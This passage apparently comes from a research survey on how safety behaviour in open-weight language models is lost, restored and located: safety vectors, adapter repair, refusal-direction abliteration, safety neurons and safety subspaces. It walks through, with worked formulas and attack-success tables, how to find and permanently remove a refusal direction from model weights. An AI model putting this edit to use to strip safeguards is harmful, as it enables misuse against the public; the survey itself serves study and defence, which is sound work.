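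Han and Takahashi extracted one direction per model family and added it as a patch to every public model in that family. In the Llama 3.2 1B group, the patch raised safety scores by an average of 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points the models had lost. An overall score that also covers cyber misuse, wrongful refusals and general ability recovered only about 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost. In the Qwen3 group, where the main problem was excessive refusal, safety rose above that of the original model, but safety gains more often came with worse handling of harmless requests or lower general ability.

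Han and Takahashi also measured how far each model's refusal direction had moved from the instruct checkpoint's. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among the Llama models and from 0.71 to 0.98 among the Qwen models, so even closely related models can differ a lot internally. This drift was only weakly related to how much a model's scores had fallen, so a deployer can't use it to tell which models need the patch. They don't claim that the patch withstands attackers who adapt to it.

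### When there were never any refusals

Most of the fine-tuned models discussed so far had some refusal behaviour to restore. But many developers publish LoRA adapters for base checkpoints, and unless they included safety data, the resulting models never learned to refuse. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of adapters on seven base models. Both adapters in a pair learned the same professional domain, such as medicine or law, but only one was also trained on safety examples. Attacks succeeded 69.8 percent of the time with the domain-only adapters and 1.4 percent of the time with those that included safety examples.

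The difference between the two adapters in a pair is the ideal correction for that domain. Arazzi and colleagues found that these corrections were nearly at right angles to each other across domains. They concluded that no fixed direction can repair an arbitrary adapter, since the corrections should be similar if a single safety vector could repair every adapter.

NeWTral is a neural network that takes the weights of an unsafe adapter and outputs a safer version. Once trained on many pairs of unsafe and safe adapters, it needs no data from a new adapter's domain. It combines a translator that makes small, precise corrections with a more aggressive one, and a router sets how much of each to use for every weight matrix. The aggressive translator reduces harmful answers partly by making all adapters alike, which also erases their expertise. On models with up to 72 billion weights, NeWTral lowered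 the average attack success rate from about 70 to 13 percent and kept about 88 percent of the domain knowledge. It also worked on 12 of 14 adapters downloaded from a public site.

The near-orthogonal corrections seem to contradict SafeGene, where one fixed adapter helped on four tasks. I think the two results are compatible. 

Two training runs differ in many ways that have nothing to do with safety, and these differences alone could make their corrections look unrelated even if they share a small common part. Many different weight changes could also produce refusals. SafeGene's models had learned to refuse before fine-tuning, so its adapter may only have had to strengthen something still there. The fixed corrections that Arazzi and colleagues tested did fall short for adapters trained on a base checkpoint.

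### Merging several fine-tuned models

Developers also merge fine-tuned models to combine their skills, but the merged model can be unsafe even when each original looks safe alone. General merging methods do not prevent this. As a baseline, Wu and colleagues tried to repair the mathematics model with TIES, a popular method that resolves conflicts between task vectors. The model's share of unsafe answers rose from 47 to 85 percent.

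Yi and colleagues designed their method, SOMF, for merged models as well as single ones. It starts from the safe checkpoint and adds the task vectors $\delta_i$ of the fine-tuned models through a shared mask $m$:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{safe}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(m \odot \delta_i).$$

The mask has one entry for every weight, which sets how much of the fine-tuning change to keep. SOMF learns the mask from pairs of safer and less safe answers, using the same kind of preference optimisation as post-training. Because SOMF trains the mask on the merged model, it can catch damage that appears only after merging. But it requires safety data and a training run for each new merge, which makes it much less convenient than adding a ready-made vector.

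### How portable is a safety vector?

RESTA, EnchTable and SafeGene provide decent evidence that a safety vector can be reused on different fine-tuned versions of one model, but the evidence doesn't go much further. EnchTable makes a new vector for each architecture, SafeGene builds an adapter for each model, and NeWTral trains a translator for each base checkpoint. The successes these papers report on Llama, Qwen and Mistral come from applying the method separately to each family, without moving a vector between them. Bhardwaj and colleagues explicitly left transfer between models to future work.

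A safety vector, like a chat vector, can only be transferred between models that share a common ancestor and have the same weight layout. A new release of the same model would be a more promising test than a new family. Lin and colleagues transferred instruction-following between Llama 3.0 and 3.1, and a safety vector might transfer the same way. Researchers would still need to measure its effect on the new release, because even within the same model family, RESTA's results range from nearly full recovery of safety to making a model less safe.

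Most of these repairs need only the instruct checkpoint, so a developer who releases it but withholds the base would block them only in particular cases, such as using EnchTable on a model that someone fine-tuned from the base. Publishing a safety vector also gives others a way to remove refusals. For example, subtracting RESTA's full safety vector from the instruct checkpoint exactly reproduces the degraded copy. Han and Takahashi raise the same concern about sharing safety directions, because an attacker can reverse the sign.

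## Removing refusal without the base checkpoint

An attacker can remove refusal using only the instruct checkpoint. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in the residual stream controls whether a chat model refuses, and that a small change to the weights permanently removes that direction. This edit, known as abliteration, requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers. It is now one of the most common ways to remove refusals from open-weight models.

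### Finding the direction

The method compares how a model represents harmful and harmless requests. Each request produces a vector in the residual stream. If $\mu$ is the average vector for the harmful requests and $\nu$ the average for the harmless ones, the direction is their difference, scaled to length one:

$$r = \mu - \nu, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with averages of (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$.

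Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual requests and leaves the consistent differences between the two sets. These could reflect a decision to refuse or recognition that a request is harmful. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and they say what it represents remains unclear.

### Two tests of cause and effect

A direction can separate two kinds of request without having any influence on the answer. Arditi and colleagues therefore intervened on it in two ways. In directional ablation, they removed the component along $\hat r$ from every residual stream vector while the model ran:

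$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x).$$

If $x$ = (2, 1) and the refusal direction $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the component to remove is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). That leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to $\hat r$. Later layers therefore receive no component along the refusal direction, but the part of the vector at right angles to it is unchanged.

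The second test adds $r$ to the vectors of harmless requests, which moves them towards the harmful average. If the direction causes refusal, ablating it should stop the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

Ablation reduced refusals of harmful requests, and addition caused refusals of ordinary ones, in all 13 chat models tested. The models came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Unedited, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. After ablation they refused far fewer, and a judge model rated many of the new answers unsafe. After addition, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

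The refusal direction also seems to matter when nobody intervenes on it. Appending certain nonsense strings to a harmful request makes a model answer it. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length did not. This was one string in one small model, so it's only weak evidence about how such attacks work in general.

### Making the edit permanent

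An attacker can get the same effect by changing the weights, so that the model never writes along $\hat r$ in the first place. For each matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream, the edit is

$$W' = W - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} W).$$

Continuing the example, let $W$ have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Then $\hat r^{\top} W$ is (2, 3), and the edit subtracts

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.8 \\ 1.6 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

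This matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, so it has rank one. The edited matrix has the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6). Both of its columns are perpendicular to $\hat r$, so its output has no component along the refusal direction for any input. Han and Takahashi's safety patch has the same form with the opposite sign.

Subtracting the full weight difference $\Delta$ would only return the base checkpoint. Abliteration instead depends on one vector with a few thousand numbers and leaves most of the assistant in place. It also isn't simply a part of $\Delta$. If post-training changed a matrix from $W_{\text{base}}$ to $W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W$, the edit removes

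$$\hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W_{\text{base}} + \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} \Delta W,$$

which includes whatever the base checkpoint already wrote along the direction. That part may not be zero, since some base models refuse too.

Arditi and colleagues tested the permanent edit on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The attack success rates were:

| Model | Unedited (%) | Edited, default system prompt (%) | Edited, no system prompt (%) |
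|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Llama 2's default prompt includes an instruction to give safe answers, and the edited models still refused most requests when it was used. But someone who has the weights also controls the system prompt, so the last column better shows what the edit makes possible.

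Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a model with 70 billion weights costs less than five dollars in computing. They argue that this doesn't substantially change the risk of publishing weights, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning.

### One direction, or many that each work?

These tests show that removing one direction is enough to stop most refusals in many models. They don't show that only one such direction exists. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that pass both causal tests instead of taking the difference between averages. They found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. A cone with basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ at right angles to one another contains every direction of the form

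$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

except zero. In every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which sampled directions controlled refusal. The weakest directions became less effective as the cones grew, especially in small models.

This is good evidence against a unique refusal direction. But each direction in a cone works on its own, so removing one may still be enough.

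Two directions at right angles can belong to the same mechanism, which may explain why removing either has the same effect. Within one layer, removing $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged if $r \cdot v = 0$. But the next layer computes a nonlinear function of the whole vector, so removing $v$ can change how strongly $r$ appears later. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

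They then looked for directions that meet a stricter condition, where removing one hardly changes how strongly any other appears at any layer. Several directions met it and still controlled refusal, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together kept raising the attack success rate, and removing four or more worked better than removing the single difference-of-averages direction. This suggests that refusal involves more than one mechanism, at least in that model. One weakness is that they optimised all the directions to produce the same target answers, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

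### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a request for something they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares the directions for 11 types of refusal in three models with seven to nine billion weights. In Gemma 2 9B, two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlapped but clearly differed. But adding any one of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusals. For example, one direction led it to explain that it isn't human, and another led it to cite safety.

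Most of the refusal rates in this comparison are close to 100 percent for both kinds of request, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. However, the paper reports a similar trade-off at weaker settings. It also uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features of which only a few are active at once, and finds a small core of features common to many types of refusal and many others specific to one type. That would explain how different directions can have such similar effects.

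*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) provides further evidence that the direction affects the reason a model gives for refusing. Adding a direction associated with missing knowledge made a model more likely to say that it didn't know, and adding one associated with safety made it more likely to cite safety. The effect on refusal rates varied a lot between model families and was strongest in Llama.

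Recognising harm may be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who extracted a direction for each. Their results suggest that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. If so, an edited model that answers everything may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### How many directions does an attacker have to remove?

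In *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), Piras, Mura and colleagues make the strongest case for removing several directions. They divided the activations for harmful requests into local regions, took one direction from each and removed two to seven together. The table gives attack success rates on the same 159 HarmBench requests. The last column uses the best single direction found with Wollschläger and colleagues' method.

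| Model | Several directions (%) | Difference of averages (%) | Best optimised direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.1 | 15.1 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.3 | 38.9 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 88.1 | 81.1 | 83.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.8 | 74.8 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.7 | 88.1 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.0 | 78.0 | 76.1 |

Removing several directions worked best on every model, but its lead over removing the single difference-of-averages direction ranged from about 5 points to more than 70. On Gemma 2, a better single direction closed most of the gap. The difference of averages failed there mainly because it was a poor choice of direction, so the result doesn't show that one direction is too few. On Llama 2 and Llama 3, a better single direction helped much less, which is stronger evidence that several directions are needed.

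The comparison also favours removing several directions, because Piras and colleagues chose the combination that a judge rated best on separate test requests. They couldn't reproduce Arditi and colleagues' 22.6 percent for Llama 2 7B and got zero. They also used the default system prompts, and Arditi and colleagues had got 79.9 percent on this model by removing one direction without the system prompt. So the Llama 2 row probably reflects the system prompt as much as the number of directions.

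Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested more systematically how many directions are needed. They define the dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably control it, beyond which adding more brings little improvement. For refusals of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, the dimensionality was one. Three extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well, which fits Wollschläger and colleagues' view that many directions can each control refusal on their own.

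However, five directions weren't enough to reliably control refusals when an instruction told the model to refuse every request, including harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a similar limit. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of requests they had other reasons to refuse, such as missing information.

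Although there are many refusal directions, an attacker can often remove refusals of harmful requests using one well-chosen direction. Llama 3 looks like an exception.

### Are newer models harder to edit?

Each model has its own refusal direction. Qwen2.5's residual stream vectors have 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-weight model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-weight model, so one model's direction can't be directly subtracted from the other's activations. Even among fine-tuned relatives of one small Llama model, Han and Takahashi found directions far from the original model's. The studies of new architectures therefore find a new direction for each model and test whether the procedure still works.

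Young made the most careful comparison across generations, using an older and a newer release from each of five pairs. Young gave every model the same search budget and the same limit on how far the edit could change its output. A judge model counted refusals on 972 harmful requests. The direction-based figures below are averages over three or four methods. The last column is for a method that directly fits a larger weight change without a refusal direction. Positive numbers mean the newer model refused more.

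| Older and newer release | Before editing (points) | After direction-based edits (points) | After the larger fitted edit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

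After direction-based edits, the newer models retained between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than their predecessors, with no uniform trend. In the two Qwen pairs, the gap was about the same before and after the edits, so the newer models seem to have been stricter from the start but no more resistant to the edit. The newer Gemma retained more refusal overall only because of a set of requests for malicious code. On the public test sets, it retained slightly less than the older one.

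When Young repeated the search on the smallest pair, the refusal rate of a typical edited model changed by about 9 points. Only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits was clearly larger than this run-to-run variation under both noise models Young tried. One method left OLMo 2 refusing 4 percent of requests and Olmo 3.1 refusing 65 percent.

But even Olmo 3.1 resisted only some edits. The larger fitted edit cut its refusal rate to 11 percent, and an edited version published by someone else had a rate of only 0.7 percent. The best edited Qwen3.8 in the study had a refusal rate of 14 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for a public version. The refusal rates of Young's edited models are therefore an upper limit on what a more determined attacker would face. Nobody knows why Olmo 3.1 resisted the direction-based edits. Its refusals may involve more directions, or later layers may compensate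 for the edit, but Young did not measure either.

### A very large model

Until 2026, nearly all the evidence came from dense models, which use all their weights for every token, with at most about 70 billion weights. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, edited GLM-5.3-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion weights. Removing one direction cut its refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests:

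| Test set | Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 97.0 | 8.0 | 89 |
| AdvBench | 97.0 | 13.1 | 84 |
| JailbreakBench | 94.0 | 15.0 | 79 |
| HarmBench | 92.0 | 16.7 | 75 |
| StrongREJECT | 99.3 | 38.0 | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 48.0 | 52 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 51.3 | 10.0 | 41 |

The drop was smallest on ForbiddenQuestions, but the unedited model refused only half of those questions, so it had less refusal to lose. Refusal was harder to remove on SimpleSafetyTests and StrongREJECT. Removing a random direction at right angles to the refusal direction had almost no effect, so the drop isn't simply damage from changing so many matrices, though Shi and colleagues tried only one random direction.

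They also measured what each part of the network contributed. On a separate set of 256 requests, editing only the attention layers cut refusals by 4 points, only the experts by 15, and only the remaining dense and shared matrices by 2. Editing all three cut refusals by 78 points, so about three quarters of the effect appeared only when they edited the parts together. This may be because several parts write the same signal, so the unedited ones can still trigger a refusal. Shi and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show where refusal is located.

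The evidence comes from one company's research group and one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which had no special defence against the attack. It still shows that neither size nor a mixture-of-experts design is enough to protect a model.

### Refusals that survive

The edited GLM model's remaining refusals were concentrated in a few subjects. On StrongREJECT, it still refused 62 percent of requests about violence, 50 percent of those about sexual content and 48 percent of those about hate and harassment, but only 15 percent of those about illegal goods and services. On HarmBench, it refused none of the 31 requests about cybercrime.

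Shi and colleagues then fitted new sets of directions to the resistant subjects, using one to twelve at a time. The unedited model refused 99 percent of the test requests on these subjects, and the edited versions still refused 20 to 47 percent. Using more directions didn't steadily reduce refusals. The 20 percent figure somewhat overstates the attack's success, because 16 percent of the answers in that condition hit the length limit before the judge could classify them.

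These refusals may depend on something other than a few fixed directions, but the experiment doesn't show what. The surviving refusals also provide little reassurance about the most serious misuse, since requests for help with crime and hacking were among those for which the edit removed refusal most completely.

### What the edit costs

Removing a refusal direction leaves a model's ordinary abilities mostly intact. For the largest model in each of their five model families, Arditi and colleagues report changes of at most 1.5 points on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects models refuse to discuss.

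Wollschläger and colleagues found larger losses on TruthfulQA in newer models, where removing the difference-of-averages direction lowered scores by 3 to 8 points. Removing their own directions lowered scores by about 2 to 4 points, so part of the damage comes from a poorly chosen direction. Shi and colleagues detected no change on four capability tests in the GLM model, but their samples were too small to rule out a 3.7-point loss on the general knowledge test.

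Across five tests, the average scores of Young's 42 main edited models changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. A single skill can decline more than the average, as when one edited OLMo 2 model lost 13 points on a programming test. Losses can also be larger when a model resists the simpler edits. A variant designed to remove refusals more thoroughly lowered Gemma 4 31B's scores by an average of 21 points, including a 53-point drop on another programming test.

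Most edits also reduced refusals of harmless requests. The GLM model refused six of the 250 safe questions in XSTest before editing and none afterward, and such refusals fell significantly in 41 of Young's 42 models. This gives people without harmful intentions a reason to use edited models.

### Complying is not the same as helping

A model that stops refusing can still fail to give useful help. A second classifier rated 75 percent of the non-refusals from Young's larger edited models, as identified by WildGuard, as harmful. The other quarter were neither refusals nor clear cases of harmful compliance. About two thirds of the non-refusals from all 42 models reached the length limit, so many were incomplete.

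Young also cites more direct evidence on competence. In one experiment, removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 10 to 47 percent, but the model's score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, edited coding models complied with requests to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded. The edit gives access to abilities the model already has, so it should matter more as open-weight models become more capable. An attack success rate measured on a small model is a poor guide to the harm someone could do with an edited version of a much stronger one.

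### Edited models as a research control

Researchers also use edited models to measure what safety training costs ordinary users. A base checkpoint is a poor comparison for this purpose, because it lacks the rest of the assistant's training as well. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four instruct models with versions of the same models from which the refusal direction had been removed. They used harmless questions that look dangerous, in English and five other languages, and asked a judge model which answer was more helpful. The cost of safety in language $L$ is the probability that the judge prefers the edited model's answer:

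$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{edited} \succ \text{instruct} \mid L).$$

The penalty was usually larger in other languages than in English, and safety training often gave less protection in those languages too. Qwen3 32B had a small penalty in some languages, mainly because its safeguards often failed to activate there.

Refusals explained most of the instruct model's disadvantage on the hardest set of questions. On the other two sets, the instruct and edited models refused about equally often in most settings, but the judge still often preferred the edited model's answers. When both models answered, the judge most often preferred an answer for being more practical or comprehensive. Refusal counts would not measure this loss of detail.

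Some refusals survive the removal of one direction, and some abilities change, so the comparison only approximates the effect of undoing safety training alone. Yoon and colleagues checked whether the edit had damaged performance in some languages more than in others, and repeated the safety training from scratch on matched checkpoints. A pair of models trained with and without safety data is a cleaner control, but developers rarely publish one.

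## Whether safety training occupies a separate part of the weights

There is good evidence that small regions of a network can control refusals, but much weaker evidence that any region contains safety behaviour and little else. In many models, removing a single direction stops most refusals. If safety training did occupy a small, separate part of the weights, developers could freeze that part during fine-tuning, and anyone with both checkpoints could cut it out of the weight difference and move it to another model.

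### Weights that refusals depend on

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for these regions in the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. They estimated how much the model's loss $L$ on a given answer would change if they set a single weight to zero:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \left| W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|.$$

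They averaged this score over harmful requests paired with refusals, and separately over ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores from the 7B model stopped the refusals. But those weights were also needed for understanding text, since average accuracy on six language tests fell from 58 to about 35 percent without them, roughly what guessing would give.

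Wei and colleagues selected the weights that scored high for safety but not for ordinary use. When they set these weights to zero, fewer than 3 percent of the total, the attack success rate rose to nearly 100 percent and accuracy stayed above 50 percent. A drop to near 50 percent would still be a real loss of ability, because guessing gives about 37 percent on these tests.

They got a cleaner result with directions. Using singular value decomposition, they found the main directions of each layer's output for the two kinds of text. If $\Pi_s$ keeps only the main directions for refusals and $\Pi_u$ those for ordinary answers, the part they removed from a matrix $W$ is

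$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi_u)\,\Pi_s W.$$

The edit targets the part of the matrix's output that lies along the refusal directions and at right angles to the ordinary ones. Using fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5 percent, it left accuracy at 58 percent. The attack success rate was 71 percent for plain requests and over 90 percent when either of two known attacks was added. Refusals were counted by keyword, so these rates may include some useless answers.

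Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the weights with the highest safety scores protects safety during fine-tuning, as it should if safety were stored only in those weights. They fine-tuned the 7B model on harmless instructions. With 10 training examples, freezing two thirds of all weights cut the attack success rate from 53 to 23 percent. With 100 examples, the same freezing cut the rate only from 94 to 89 percent. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

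### Safety layers

A coarser approach is to look for whole layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small group of consecutive layers in the middle of the network is crucial for telling harmful requests from normal ones. The search first compares the vectors that the two kinds of request produce at each layer to find where they begin to diverge. It then scales the weights of the candidate layers up or down and measures how often the model refuses harmless questions that look dangerous. The group's boundaries are chosen so that scaling has the strongest effect on this refusal rate.

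Freezing these layers reportedly preserved refusals during fine-tuning, whereas freezing the weights that Wei and colleagues identified did not. This may be because freezing a whole layer preserves its entire computation, while freezing scattered weights leaves others in the same layer free to change. But the result may not be reliable. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the safety layers in four models and could not reproduce the published result in any of them.

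### Safety neurons

In this research, a neuron usually means one hidden unit in a layer's feed-forward part (MLP). Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for safety neurons by running a model from before and after safety training on the same text and ranking each neuron by how much its activation differed. They then let the less safe version write an answer and, at every token, replaced the activations of the top-ranked neurons with those from the safer version.

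Replacing the activations of about 20,000 neurons, or 3 to 6 percent of the total, recovered over 90 percent of the effect of safety training. Another model scored the answers for harm, with lower scores being safer. Llama 2 7B scored −2.4 before safety training and −11.8 after it. Replacing the activations in the version without safety training lowered its score to −12.0. The method even lowered the base checkpoint's score, from 2.2 to −7.2. Replacing the activations of the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect.

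This is strong evidence that the signal passes through these neurons, but weaker evidence about where a developer's post-training puts safety. Chen and colleagues used a training method that can only rescale the activations of MLP neurons, so safety training could not act anywhere else. The copied activations also depend on everything the safer model computed in earlier layers. The neurons that changed most in safety training overlapped heavily with those that changed most in helpfulness training, and setting the shared neurons to their values from helpfulness training made the model less safe.

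Disabling neurons gives similar results. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identified, for each language, neurons that respond to harmful requests but not to normal ones. Switching them off in Qwen3-8B raised the average attack success rate across languages by about 26 percent, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) found that amplifying the English safety neurons also reduced harmful answers in other languages. The effect varied, and the safety neurons for less widely used languages overlapped less with the English ones.

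Studies mostly find these neurons in the middle and later layers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, tested every MLP neuron in several Llama and Qwen models for a stronger response to harmful requests, and found very few safety neurons in the early layers. They also excluded neurons that responded strongly to ordinary test questions. For each neuron, they calculated

$$\rho = \frac{\mu_{\text{test}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}},$$

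where each $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation on one kind of prompt. A value near 0 means that the neuron treats test questions like other benign prompts, and a value near 1 means that it responds to them as it does to harmful ones.

Holding about 2,500 of the remaining neurons at the level they usually reach on harmful requests makes the model refuse. In Qwen2.5-7B, where these are 0.23 percent of the neurons, this cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 24.1 to 1.7 percent. But when Zhao and colleagues made the change permanent, the model's score for ordinary conversation fell from 7.40 to 5.86 out of 10, and it refused 12.5 percent of harmless requests. Some of that is unavoidable, because the edit sets these neurons as if every request were harmful.

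Researchers agree less about the type of layer. Liang and colleagues note that some studies place safety neurons in the feed-forward layers and others in the attention layers. The disagreement may come partly from where researchers looked, since Chen and colleagues examined only feed-forward neurons.

### Do different data find the same region?

A region that belongs to the model should turn up whichever harmful requests researchers use to find it. Li and colleagues tested this by running each method on ten sets of safety data and measuring the overlap between the ten regions $R_1, \dots, R_{10}$:

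$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R_1 \cap \dots \cap R_{10}|}{|R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_{10}|}.$$

Intersection over union is 1 if all ten regions are identical. The researchers repeated the measurement after removing whatever the same method marked as important for ordinary instructions.

| Method | Overlap | Overlap without ordinary-use parts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, ranked by effect on loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
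| Weights, ranked by effect on layer output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| LoRA weights, Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| LoRA weights, Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

They conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region that is independent of the data. The low overlap is weaker evidence against such a region than it looks, because a weight counts as overlap only if all ten regions contain it. If ten regions of equal size all share the same 80 percent of their weights and have nothing else in common, the intersection is 0.8 of one region and the union is 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the IoU is only 0.29. Ten small random regions would have almost no overlap.

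The first four rows are therefore compatible with a common core of weights, plus others that depend on the data. But the overlap falls sharply once the parts needed for ordinary instructions are removed, so much of that core is probably not specific to safety. It would be risky to rely on freezing a region found with one dataset to protect against every kind of misuse.

### The case against a safety subspace

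In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined whether the main directions of the weight difference form a "safety subspace", a set of directions that developers could protect without affecting other abilities. Several defences assume that such a subspace exists.

For each matrix, they decomposed the change from the base to the instruct checkpoint as $\Delta = U\Sigma V^{\top}$ and took the first $k$ columns of $U$, the output directions along which post-training changed the matrix most. With these columns in $U_k$, the two projections are

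$$P_k = U_k U_k^{\top}, \qquad P_k^{\perp} = I - P_k.$$

If later fine-tuning changes the matrix by $\Delta_T$, then $P_k\Delta_T$ is the part of that change that writes along the main directions of post-training, and $P_k^{\perp}\Delta_T$ is the rest. Directional ablation also uses a projection, but with a single direction and on an activation instead of a weight change.

They ran four experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B.

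They fine-tuned each instruct model once on mathematics and once on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each change that lay in the subspace of main directions. The share of the change that remained, measured by its squared size, was about the same for both kinds of training. It was also about the same for random directions. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should have contained a larger share of the change from harmful training than from mathematics training.

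The effects on behaviour did differ. The table shows the results of keeping either the top half of the directions or a random half. GPT-4o-mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Model | Maths accuracy, before and after full training (%) | Top half (%) | Random half (%) | Harm score, before and after full training | Top half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
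| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47, 61 | 55 | 53 | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61, 72 | 65 | 64 | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74, 81 | 76 | 75 | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13, 36 | 25 | 22 | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20, 30 | 26 | 25 | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The top directions made both mathematics training and harmful training more effective. Ponkshe and colleagues attribute this to general sensitivity, meaning that post-training changed the model's behaviour mainly through directions to which the rest of the network responds strongly. Suppose that later layers multiply a change along one direction by 5 and a change along another by 1. A step of 0.1 then has an effect of 0.5 along the first and 0.1 along the second, whether the training data is mathematical or harmful.

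The table doesn't quite support the claim that harmful and mathematics training gain equally from the top directions. In Llama 2 7B, the top half of the directions preserved 52 percent of the rise in harmfulness, and a random half preserved 25 percent. For mathematics, the figures were 60 and 50 percent. Harmful training gained more than mathematics training in four of the five models, and about the same in Llama 3.2 1B. The main directions may therefore have somewhat more to do with safety than with mathematics, but the evidence is weak, because accuracy is hard to compare with a five-point harm score and some of the mathematics differences are only a point.

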